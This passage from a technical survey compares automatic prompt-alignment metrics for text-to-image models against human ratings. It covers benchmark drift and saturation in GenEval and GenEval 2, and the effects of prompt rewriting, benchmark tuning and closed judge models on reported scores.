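- The spatial scorer compares the centres of the boxes. It can't handle "behind" or "in front of".
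- The counting scorer gives 1 for a correct count, 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing object, then averages over the types of object. This is equivalent to T2I-CompBench's rule.

In the running example, SANEval could detect the swapped colours in B and the third cup in C. It has no scorer for exclusions, so the spoon in D would still not lower the score.

Pramanik and colleagues compared three automatic scores with the average ratings that four people gave 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. They included only objects that all three detectors could recognise. The Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.222 for SANEval, −0.016 for T2I-CompBench++ and −0.030 for GenEval. For counting, it was 0.241 for SANEval and −0.249 for T2I-CompBench++. These two use equivalent scoring rules for counts, so the difference must come from how they parse the prompts and detect the objects.

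SANEval's lead is less impressive than it looks. The 0.222 correlation uses average ratings rounded to whole numbers. Without rounding, it falls to 0.104, and the Spearman correlation is 0.075, which is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Rounding discards information, so a correlation that doubles because of it isn't robust. Disagreement between raters doesn't explain the low values, because the four raters agreed closely. The comparison also puts GenEval at a disadvantage, because GenEval has no rules for shape or texture.

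Pramanik and colleagues also inspected 24,012 of SANEval's detections by hand and found 96.6% correct. That figure covers only the boxes the system returned, not the objects it missed, and missed objects make correct images lose points. Removing the synonym steps lowered scores by 43% to 76%, so the results depend heavily on those steps, but this doesn't show that the higher scores are more accurate.

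The language models bring back some of the variability that fixed rules avoid. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Llama 4 throughout the pipeline changed scores by 0.046 on average, and by up to 0.105 for spatial relations, even though the rule for comparing boxes stayed the same. The six generators' average scores on the template prompts were all between 0.42 and 0.50, so a change of that size can reorder them.

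## How far the metrics agree with human judges

Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval on one set of rated images, and Huang and colleagues tested the tools in T2I-CompBench on another. Their results can't be compared directly because the images, prompts and rating forms all differed. A fair comparison needs many metrics scored on the same images against the same human ratings, and three collections now allow this.

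### Three collections of rated images

| Collection | Images and prompts compared | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA160 | 800 images, 160 prompts | Match with the prompt, from 1 to 5 |
| GenAI-Bench | 9,600 images, 1,600 prompts | Match with the prompt, from 1 to 5 |
| RichHF-18K (test part) | 955 images, 493 prompts | Match with the prompt on a five-point scale, plus the location of each mistake |

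Hu and colleagues built TIFA160 in 2023 with images from five generators: minDALL-E, VQ-Diffusion and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two people rated each image by how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, under instructions to ignore image quality. Objects counted for more than attributes, and an image that lacked an object also lost credit for everything the prompt said about that object. DSG calculates its score in a similar way, so TIFA160 may favour question-based metrics.

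GenAI-Bench has six images per prompt. Each prompt has a tag for every skill it tests, such as counting or comparison, so researchers can measure agreement for each skill. Lin and colleagues initially published ratings for only 527 of the prompts, so early correlations on GenAI-Bench aren't comparable with those on the full set.

RichHF-18K has the most detailed annotation form. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) explains that annotators click on each place where the image departs from the prompt, and each click covers a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. They then mark the words in the prompt that the image doesn't match. For image B in the running example, they would click on the cups and the vase and mark "blue" and "red". They also give separate scores for plausibility, alignment, aesthetics and overall quality, which should help keep an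 image's beauty from affecting its alignment score.

### The rating form can change the winner

Wiles and colleagues tested how much the rating method matters. They generated images with four models and had people rate them in four ways: by scoring them from 1 to 5, by marking each word of the prompt as shown or not, by answering DSG-style questions, and by choosing between two images side by side. They collected more than 100,000 annotations.

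The Gecko study also used two prompt sets of about 1,000 prompts each. Gecko(R) resamples prompts from older collections. Gecko(S) divides each skill into sub-skills and uses prompts that a language model wrote for each one, so that counting, for example, includes both "1 cat" and "1 cat and 3 dogs".

These are the average ratings on Gecko(R), rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Image model | Word by word | 1 to 5 | Questions |
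|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a close second on two forms and last on the third. The ranking also depends on the prompts. On Gecko(S), Muse had the highest average on all three forms and Stable Diffusion 1.5 the lowest. Some of these differences are noise, and after a significance test Wiles and colleagues judged SDXL and Muse about equal on Gecko(R).

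A form can also contain a mistake. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", people gave three of the four images full marks on both the 1-to-5 scale and the word-by-word form. Those images got only 0.5 on the question form, because one question asked whether there were cars.

The rankings of metrics change in the same way. The next table compares six metrics on Gecko(R). The last two used the VLM Gemini Flash as the judge, while TIFA and DSG used the older PaLI.

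| Metric | Spearman correlation with 1-to-5 ratings | Side-by-side choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.16 | 54.4% |
| PyramidCLIP similarity | 0.27 | 64.3% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 41.7% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| VQAScore | 0.54 | 73.1% |
| Gecko | 0.58 | 72.2% |

DSG agrees with human ratings much better than PyramidCLIP, a variant of CLIP, does, but it is about 15 points worse at predicting which of two images people prefer. The many ties in DSG's scores probably explain much of this gap.

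Wiles and colleagues also use the name Gecko for their question-based metric, which changes TIFA in three ways. A language model first marks every word that an image could show, then writes a question for each, so that fewer requirements are missed. A second model removes questions that the prompt doesn't support. The score then uses the judge model's relative confidence in the right answer instead of counting each answer as simply right or wrong. On Gecko(R), these changes raised the Pearson correlation with the 1-to-5 ratings from 0.32 to 0.51, and removing unsupported questions contributed about half of the gain.

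### The fullest comparison so far

In October 2026, Ramos and colleagues published a comparison across all three collections. It includes their own metric, DEPICT, which averages VQAScore's whole-prompt score with a question-based score that drops the fixed-yes assumption. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings for a selection of the metrics:

| Metric | Judge or base model | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
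|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 0.340 | 0.621 | 0.275 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 0.354 | 0.428 | 0.392 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| FGA-BLIP2 | BLIP-2 | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.512 |
| DynEval | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
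| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

Ramos and colleagues ran VQAScore and DEPICT themselves and took the other figures in this table from earlier publications with a matching procedure.

If scores and ratings both followed bell curves, a metric with a Spearman correlation of 0.72 would put about 76% of randomly chosen pairs of images in the same order as people do. CLIPScore, with a correlation of 0.168, would match people on about 56% of pairs, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

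The paper's Pearson correlations need more caution because Ramos and colleagues first fitted a flexible S-shaped curve from the metric's scores to the ratings, which can make a poor metric look better. This may partly explain why CLIPScore's Pearson correlation on RichHF-18K is so much higher than its Spearman correlation.

### Better judge or better formula?

DEPICT's lead in that table comes mostly from the model it uses as a judge. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the judge, DEPICT scores 0.630 on GenAI-Bench, barely above VQAScore's 0.628. Switching to the larger Qwen3.5-27B raises DEPICT's score by 0.090.

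To isolate the formula, Ramos and colleagues also ran four metrics with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge for all of them:

| Metric | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Winoground group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5% |
| Soft-TIFA (arithmetic mean) | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% |

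DEPICT leads Soft-TIFA by 0.174 on GenAI-Bench, so the formula matters. But DEPICT's lead over the best alternative is small, and it is statistically significant only on GenAI-Bench, where it is 0.022. DEPICT also takes about five times as long per image as VQAScore.

The choice of judge model matters at least as much. Across eleven judge models, VQAScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench ranged from 0.462 to 0.723. Size is not the main reason, since Qwen3.5-4B reached 0.695, almost the same as the 27-billion-parameter version. The lowest correlation came from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model with no separate vision encoder, while a smaller Gemma 4 model reached 0.617. Larger judge models helped more on Winoground, where VQAScore's group score rose from 66.2% with Qwen3.5-4B to 75.5% with Qwen3.5-27B.

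A researcher with an old VQAScore setup would therefore gain more from replacing CLIP-FlanT5 than from changing the formula. Changing the formula is worthwhile mainly for those who use DSG or another metric with hard yes/no answers.

### Two kinds of score, different mistakes

When both metrics use the same judge, Soft-TIFA agrees with human ratings more than VQAScore does on TIFA160, but much less on GenAI-Bench. The TIFA160 rating instructions may explain Soft-TIFA's lead there. Its deficit on GenAI-Bench comes mostly from the harder prompts. On prompts that need only basic skills, the two metrics' correlations with human ratings are close, at 0.661 for Soft-TIFA and 0.685 for VQAScore. On prompts that need an advanced skill, they drop to 0.357 and 0.607. Negated prompts seem to be the main cause of Soft-TIFA's drop, since its correlations for the other four advanced skills are all at least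 0.50.

The two kinds of score also fail on different images. Ramos and colleagues compared VQAScore, a whole-prompt score, with the question-based half of DEPICT on pairs of GenAI-Bench images. The two scores ordered 19% of the pairs differently. On those pairs, VQAScore was right 53% of the time and the question-based score 47%, so neither was much more reliable than the other. Their average was right 60% of the time, because it follows whichever score separates the two images more strongly.

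The improvement is real but small, since averaging can only change the order of the 19% of pairs on which the two scores disagree. Raising accuracy on those pairs from 53% to 60% increases the share of all pairs ordered correctly by about 1.3 percentage points.

Averaging also hides which score was low. For this reason, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the two scores separate in *WeGenBench*. Their checklist has nearly 18,000 yes/no questions, and a second VLM, fine-tuned on expert reviews, lists the faults of the whole image and scores it from 1 to 10. They argue that an image can pass every checklist item and still make no sense as a whole, while an overall review can miss a small local mistake. Separate scores are more useful to a developer who wants to fix a model, though the average is better for ranking images.

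### Are the test images too easy to tell apart?

All of these correlations pool images from many prompts, which can overstate how well a metric agrees with people. Suppose a collection contains two images for the easy prompt "a red vase", which people rate 5 and 4, and two for the running example, which they rate 2 and 1. A metric that gives both vase images 0.9 and both cup images 0.3 has a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the ratings, even though its scores only separate the easier prompt from the harder one and don't show which of two images for the same prompt is better.

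A wide range of image quality also raises a metric's agreement with human judges. If half of the images are nearly perfect and the other half are missing most of their objects, even a crude metric will rank most pairs as the judges do.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024) introduced the T2IScoreScore test to deal with this. It collects many images for each prompt and arranges them in a graph by their errors. For the running example, image A would be at the top. Below it would be images with one mistake, such as the third cup in C, and below those would be images with both the third cup and a blue vase. The test checks whether a metric's scores fall at each step as errors accumulate, and whether the scores of images with different errors are clearly separated.

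On this test, the more expensive VLM-based metrics did at most slightly better than CLIPScore and similar metrics. Question-based metrics that used GPT-4V did best, but they cost far more to run.

This contrasts sharply with the correlations above, where CLIPScore comes last. The criticism of pooled correlations still applies, since Ramos and colleagues also pool their images across prompts. But the finding about CLIPScore is probably out of date, because it comes from April 2024, when VLMs were much weaker. On Winoground, which also requires a metric to separate very similar material, VQAScore with a current judge reaches 75.5%, compared with the 8% that Thrush and colleagues measured for CLIP. Winoground doesn't use graded errors or generated images, though, so rerunning T2IScoreScore with current judges would settle the question better.

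### Long prompts

The prompts in TIFA160 and GenAI-Bench average between 10 and 13 words. Agreement with people is much lower on longer ones.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LongT2IBench*, collected 14,000 images for 3,000 prompts with an average of 82 words. GPT-4 converted each prompt into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, and people corrected the graphs. Annotators then marked each element as present or absent, and the human score is the share of elements present. The Spearman correlations fall as prompts get longer:

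| Metric | 30–50 words | More than 110 words |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.224 | 0.209 |
| ImageReward | 0.283 | −0.023 |
| VQAScore | 0.504 | 0.242 |
| Q-Eval-Score | 0.470 | 0.422 |
| LongT2IExpert | 0.781 | 0.431 |

Even the correlation of LongT2IExpert, a VLM that Yang and colleagues trained on their own annotations, falls by almost half. The limit on text length explains only part of the problem, because it affects metrics built on encoders like CLIP's but not those built on VLMs. Mistakes are also hard to find, and LongT2IExpert correctly identified only 25.8% of the elements that were missing or wrong, compared with 60.7% of those that were present.

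In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) introduced LPG-Bench, which has 200 prompts averaging more than 250 words and images from 13 models. They considered ratings from 1 to 5 too unreliable for such long prompts, so 15 annotators compared images in pairs and could declare a tie. This produced 12,832 pairs with a clear winner.

CLIPScore chose the winner 48.5% of the time, PickScore 49.4% and VQAScore 58.2%. The best existing metric was LMM4LMM, a VLM trained to score images, at 59.2%.

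Wang and colleagues propose TIT-Score. A VLM describes the image, a text-embedding model turns the description and the prompt into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. This avoids asking the VLM for a judgement, and it compares text with text, which current models do well. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the descriptions, TIT-Score was right 66.4% of the time. A version in which a language model compares the two texts reached 66.5%. They tried TIT-Score with many VLMs but list only one result for VQAScore, so VQAScore might narrow the gap with a newer VLM.

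The paper also had VLMs score each image directly, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose the winner only 4.1% of the time. It attributes such results to the instability of direct scoring. But unstable scores would pick the winner about half the time, so it is more likely that the model gave both images the same score in most pairs and that the analysis counted ties as mistakes.

The metrics don't agree well with each other either. *JoLT* (Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues, August 2026) scored 1,600 high-resolution images with nine alignment metrics. Its prompts were shorter, averaging 36 words, but each combined at least four unrelated things, such as a flooded hotel lobby with a print shop and citrus trees. The average Spearman correlation between two metrics was 0.245. The highest was 0.88, between two versions of DSG, and no two metrics of different types correlated above 0.48.

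Low agreement between metrics doesn't show which of them is wrong, and some of it is to be expected here because all the images came from the same base model and probably matched their prompts about equally well. Better evidence comes from a small user study that compared JoLT, the researchers' own method for producing detailed images, with three alternatives. Participants said JoLT's images matched the prompt better than those of two alternatives in 69% and 68% of comparisons, and about as well as those of the third. Yet DSG, VQAScore and TIT-Score all ranked JoLT last.

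Participants also answered a question about detail, and a preference for detailed images may have affected their answers about the prompt. This effect seems to have been limited, since in the third comparison people found JoLT's images more detailed 76% of the time but a better match only 48.5% of the time. Koroglu and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between metrics that check elements one by one and those that evaluate the whole image. That doesn't quite fit, because VQAScore uses only one question about the whole prompt. Extra detail may simply make the requested objects harder for any VLM to find.

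### Ranking models and judging single images

A metric can be unreliable on single images and still rank image models well. On LPG-Bench, TIT-Score chose the wrong image in about a third of the pairs, but its ranking of the 13 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.929 with the human ranking.

Averaging over many prompts can let a metric rank two models correctly even if it often misjudges individual pairs of images. Suppose people prefer model X's image to model Y's on 75% of prompts, and a metric agrees with people 66% of the time, with random errors. The metric will then score X higher on about 58% of prompts (0.75 × 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.34), which over 200 prompts ranks X above Y about 99% of the time. If people prefer X on only 60% of prompts, the metric scores X higher on about 53%, and the ranking is right only about 82% of the time, so ranking close models reliably takes many more prompts.

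Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors. FGA-BLIP2 ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 first of the 13 models, while people ranked it twelfth. CLIPScore ranked Kolors third, and people ranked it last. CLIPScore's ranking of all 13 models correlated slightly negatively with the human one (−0.159). In Wiles and colleagues' comparison of four models, CLIP sometimes rated the worse model significantly better, while the other metrics missed some real differences but never reversed one.

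Some uses, such as generating several candidates and keeping the best, require the metric to rank images made from the same prompt. A metric that only separates easy prompts from hard ones can't do this. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports that keeping the image with the highest VQAScore out of three to nine candidates raised the average human rating of DALL-E 3 and SDXL images by 0.2 to 0.3 on the five-point scale. Choosing by CLIPScore often left the rating unchanged or lowered it. Choosing by VQAScore therefore improves the average result, though it will often discard an image that people would have preferred.

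### The limit set by disagreement between raters

No metric can match human ratings perfectly, because people rate the same image differently. Two people rated each image in TIFA160, and their overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67. Alpha works with graded scales, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

This gives a rough upper limit. If the scores of two raters have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent, the highest correlation that a perfect metric can have with their average is:

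√(2r / (1 + r))

If we treat the alpha of 0.67 as the correlation between two raters, a perfect metric would have a correlation of about 0.90 with the average of their ratings. A third person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.73 with that average, since they contain errors too. DynEval, at 0.802, and DEPICT, at 0.780, are both higher than 0.73, so on these images they probably predict the average rating better than one more rater would.

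The limit is lower for some forms and images. On Gecko(R), alpha was between 0.66 and 0.82 when people marked individual words, but as low as 0.36 when they rated Stable Diffusion 1.5's images from 1 to 5. It averaged 0.45 for side-by-side choices. Wiles and colleagues also found that people's ratings of single images predicted side-by-side choices about 70% of the time, even on the prompts with the best agreement. TIT-Score's 66% on LPG-Bench may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, although LPG-Bench's prompts are very different.

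More raters per image raise the limit. With five instead of two, the same calculation gives 0.95 for TIFA160, assuming the disagreements are random. But if half the raters read an ambiguous prompt one way and half the other, more ratings will only make the average settle in the middle, and a metric that consistently applies either reading will appear wrong.

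## How benchmarks lose validity as image models improve

Researchers check a benchmark against human ratings of particular images. New image models come out every few months, but the benchmark's prompts and judge usually stay the same so that scores remain comparable. Keeping them fixed can make the benchmark less valid in two ways.

**Benchmark drift** is a decline in a benchmark's agreement with human judgments as the images it scores change. For example, if a new model generates image A from the running example as a watercolour and the detector misses one of the two blue cups, the benchmark fails the image even though it matches the prompt.

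A benchmark is **saturated** when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If every leading model produces a correct image for a prompt nearly every time, that prompt can't be used to tell which model is better, even with a perfect judge.

A better judge corrects drift, but saturation requires harder prompts. Drift can also hide saturation, because a judge that marks correct images as wrong makes a solved benchmark look unsolved. This happened to GenEval, the detector-based benchmark from 2023.

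### The GenEval audit

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published an audit of GenEval with 23,226 human annotations of images from eight models. Six of the models also generated images from longer, rewritten versions of GenEval's prompts. Three raters judged whether each image matched its original prompt, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

| Image model | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
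|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's score was about two points too high for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and three points too low for SDXL, both of which came out before the benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 17.7 points too low. GenEval ranked Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first.

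Many papers report gains of two to three points on GenEval over the previous best model, but GenEval underrates some models more than others. Among the four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art (FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini), its error ranges from 8.9 points for Bagel to 17.7 for Gemini, so a comparison between two of them can be wrong by almost nine points. Small gains between two versions of the same model are probably more trustworthy, because GenEval is likely to make similar mistakes on both. Kamath and colleagues list eleven papers that used GenEval as a primary test, including those for Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image.

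The audit also shows saturation. With rewritten prompts, people judged between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from the same four models correct. Each figure is based on 553 images and has a margin of error of about two points, so the ranking of the four models is unreliable. One of them, FLUX.1-dev, came out in August 2024, so GenEval was nearly solved more than a year before the audit.

### Why the gap grew

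Kamath and colleagues attribute the errors of GenEval's detector to its training on COCO photographs, where dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one drawn by Bagel as a bench. For the prompt "a toothbrush above a bus", Bagel drew the toothbrush in the right place, but the detector labelled it a bird. COCO's toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or in someone's hand, so the detector had probably learned to associate small objects in the sky with birds.

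These examples of detector failures don't show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar images. Some of the gap would have appeared even if the detector had stayed as accurate as before. Suppose GenEval's rules wrongly fail 12% of correct images and wrongly pass 12% of incorrect ones. When most images are incorrect, as with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the wrong passes outnumber the wrong failures, and the score is about two points too high. When 92% of images are correct, nearly all the mistakes are wrong failures, and the score is about ten points too low.

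This rough calculation is not from the paper, and it uses error rates chosen to fit. Still, on the original prompts it reproduces the gap to within about 1.5 points for six of the eight models. For FLUX.1-dev and Gemini, the gaps are about five and seven points larger than calculated, so unfamiliar images may matter mainly for those two.

GenEval may also have been less accurate at the start than the audit suggests. In the original study by Ghosh and colleagues, it scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 seven points lower than human raters did, though that study used different raters, a different form and fewer prompts than the audit. The audit's trend is still informative because it used the same method for all eight models, but the claim that GenEval began within three points of human ratings depends on whose ratings are used.

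### VLM judges can drift too

The problem persists when a VLM replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore, which uses one question about the whole prompt, with three generations of the same judge: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). They measured how well the scores separated passing from failing images for each of the eight image models.

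With each judge, VQAScore agreed well with people on images from models older than the judge, but progressively less well on images from newer models. Soft-TIFA, which uses a separate question for each atom, lost less agreement. Across all the images, replacing the oldest judge with the newest raised VQAScore's AUROC from 87.0% to 92.4%, but raised the AUROC of Soft-TIFA's geometric mean only from 93.0% to 94.5%.

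Kamath and colleagues suggest that simple questions about single atoms are easier to answer on unfamiliar images. This is plausible, but the test is small. All eight image models came out before Qwen3-VL, so only the two older judges can show a decline. The results for weak image models are also noisy, because people passed only about ten of the 400 rated images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA could drift in the same way over a longer time.

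### GenEval 2

GenEval 2 is a replacement for GenEval. Like the original, it fills templates at random. Its 800 prompts contain three to ten atoms, with 100 prompts at each length. They range from "two metal toys" (three atoms) to "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" (ten atoms). The vocabulary has 40 objects, only half of which are COCO categories, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), six spatial relations, three verbs and the numbers from two to seven.

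People checked every atom in images for half of the prompts. One person rated each image, after a pilot in which three people gave unanimous ratings 91% of the time. The table gives the percentage of atoms that were correct and the percentage of images with no mistakes:

| Image model | Atoms | Atoms, rewritten prompts | Whole prompts | Whole prompts, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | – | 2.5 | – |
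| SDXL | 45.3 | – | 4.3 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5 | 69.3 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 80.4 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 76.8 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 85.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best results on both measures, with 85.3% of atoms and 35.8% of whole prompts correct. As with Gemini's figures earlier, much of the gap arises because a whole prompt passes only if every atom is correct. If each atom were correct 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, about 38% of images would pass on average over the eight prompt lengths, which is close to the actual 35.8%. This approximation does not appear in the paper.

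The fall is steeper on long prompts than on average, with only 4% of Gemini's images passing at ten atoms. Long prompts contain more counts and relations, the hardest kinds of atom, but that doesn't account for the fall. Multiplying Gemini's average accuracy for each kind of atom in the flamingo prompt predicts a pass rate of about 22%. Individual atoms must therefore be harder to get right in a crowded prompt.

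When GenEval 2 was released, image models still had plenty of room to improve on it, mostly on the longer prompts. Scores on the short prompts may saturate well before scores on the long ones, so the scores for each length will be more useful than the average.

### Prompt rewriting

Rewriting prompts changes what a benchmark measures, because the image model works from the expanded prompt while the judge compares the image with the original. In one rewritten GenEval prompt, "a photo of two backpacks" becomes a black backpack and a navy one standing side by side on a wooden floor, with details of their zips and straps. Describing each object separately probably makes it easier for the image model to draw the right number.

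Rewriting prompts can affect scores more than moving between two generations of image models. On GenEval, it raised the human-judged pass rate from 73.1% to 95.3% for FLUX.1-dev, but only from 93.1% to 96.7% for Gemini. On GenEval 2, it nearly doubled FLUX.1-dev's pass rate for whole prompts and hardly changed Gemini's. Google's image generators already expand prompts internally, which may be why Gemini gained so little from a second expansion.

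Rewriting prompts can also affect the metrics. It made GenEval's error larger for four of the six models and smaller for Qwen-Image and Gemini. On GenEval 2, VQAScore's AUROC with Qwen3-VL fell from 93.5% for images from the original prompts to 90.5% for images from the rewritten ones, while Soft-TIFA's stayed at about 94%.

Published rankings can depend on whether they allow prompt rewriting. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best overall score among open models on Qwen-Image-Bench, which tests quality, aesthetics, prompt alignment, realism and creativity. Its model scores 53.53 on the English prompts, in a comparison that excludes results obtained with rewriting. The Boogu Team's technical report, *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), reports 53.73 for one of the team's open models with rewriting and 51.00 without it. Both ways of comparing are reasonable, because a user of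 a finished product wants to know how the whole system performs, while a researcher who has changed only the image model should keep the rewriter fixed.

### Tuning models to a benchmark

Scores can also rise because developers train models for the benchmark. GenEval's six templates and 80 objects are public, so developers can easily produce thousands of similar prompts and reward a model for passing the same checks. Some researchers now avoid such training. *DiffusionBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for training image models, skips fine-tuning on datasets such as BLIP-3o-60K "to avoid metric hacking".

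The Boogu Team calls leakage of test data into training sets "pervasive". If an image model has trained on a benchmark's prompts, its score may partly reflect memorization. The team's report doesn't measure how often this happens, so it is hard to say how much leakage has inflated published scores.

Researchers are already training on prompts like GenEval 2's. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, built an agent called GenRevisit, in which a VLM inspects each image, decides whether to edit it or start again, and can return to an earlier attempt. It may generate or edit up to five times per prompt. These are its average scores on Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, with Qwen-Image-2512 as the image model:

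| System | GenEval 2 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 alone | 29.0 |
| With an untrained agent | 49.7 |
| With an agent trained on examples | 81.5 |
| With further reinforcement learning | 84.3 |

The examples came from a training set made for GenEval 2, and this training accounts for the largest gain. The agent also submits whichever attempt has the highest Soft-TIFA score, and the benchmark grades that image with the same formula. The agent could therefore choose an image because the judge mistakenly scored it too high. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the same agent scored 89.3 on GenEval++, a related benchmark, compared with 66.8 for the original Qwen-Image alone. Human ratings of the submitted images would show how much of the improvement is real.

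### Closed judges that change or disappear

Many benchmarks use a commercial VLM as the judge, such as GPT-4o in TIIF-Bench and several others. Kamath and colleagues advise against this because OpenAI can update or withdraw the model, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores. They recommend strong open models, whose weights researchers can keep.

*IGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for infographics, scored ten image models with judges from Google, Zhipu AI and OpenAI. The three rankings were nearly identical, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.95, but the scores differed a lot. Qwen-Image got 0.33 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.45 from GPT-5 Mini and 0.51 from GLM-4.5V. When a benchmark replaces a retired judge, the scores of new models therefore can't be compared with those the old judge gave to earlier models.

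The correlations are also high partly because the image models' scores ranged widely, from about 0.1 to 0.9. The order of models with similar scores did depend on the judge. Qwen-Image ranked seventh with one judge and fifth with the other two.

### Do GenEval and DPG-Bench still track ability?

Some developers no longer treat the older benchmarks as serious evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues report results on GenEval and DPG-Bench, which has 1,065 long, detailed prompts, but only for continuity with earlier papers. They say neither benchmark reliably tracks what modern models can do. They cite the Boogu report for this claim, so the two reports aren't independent evidence.

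The Boogu Team compared six models' scores on both benchmarks with their positions on a public leaderboard where people vote for the image they prefer. GPT-Image-2 ranked first by votes but, according to the report, only in the middle on both benchmarks. The team also says that one configuration of its own model scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the stronger version it released scored 0.85.

The votes are better evidence against DPG-Bench than against GenEval. In the report's fuller tables, GPT-Image-2 ranks thirteenth of 17 models on DPG-Bench but second of 14 on GenEval. Votes also reflect beauty, so a benchmark of faithfulness shouldn't match them exactly. The audit by Kamath and colleagues is stronger evidence against GenEval than the votes are, because its raters judged only whether the image matched the prompt.

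Qwen-Image-2512 is newer than Qwen-Image and does better on Qwen-Image-Bench, but it scores lower on GenEval, at 0.75 compared with 0.87. The lower score may not be an error, since GenEval 2 also scores the newer model lower, at 29.0 compared with 33.8. The newer model may be worse at following short, literal prompts.

GenEval and DPG-Bench are nearly saturated. Thirteen of the 14 models in the Boogu report's GenEval table score between 0.82 and 0.90, and all 17 in its DPG-Bench table score between 83.8 and 89.8 out of 100. Many of the differences between models with adjacent GenEval scores are no larger than the variation caused by random starting noise. GenEval can still reveal a serious weakness in a new model, but it is no longer a good way to choose between the best ones.

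### The newest image models

Few of the newest models have GenEval 2 scores. The most recent results for a closed model come from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who report a geometric mean of 63.4 for Google's Nano Banana 2, up from 44.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This suggests substantial progress, though the geometric mean tends to be well above the share of images that people judge to match their prompts.

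*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. Its benchmark has 801 prompts chosen to be very hard but still checkable, such as a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. The prompts cover nine areas, including large quantities, physical consistency, text, and reasoning to a result the prompt doesn't state.

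Each prompt has its own scoring program. A VLM first answers easy questions, such as whether the picture shows any dice, and the picture scores zero if it fails any of them. For most of the hard questions, the system then marks the evidence on the image, for example by drawing a box around each die or a line along the compass needle. A VLM checks the marks, and the system redraws bad ones. Fixed code then counts the boxes or tests whether the line reaches the sun. If the marks never become accurate, the benchmark drops that prompt for that model.

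The strict score is the percentage of the remaining prompts on which an image passes every hard question. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

| System | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
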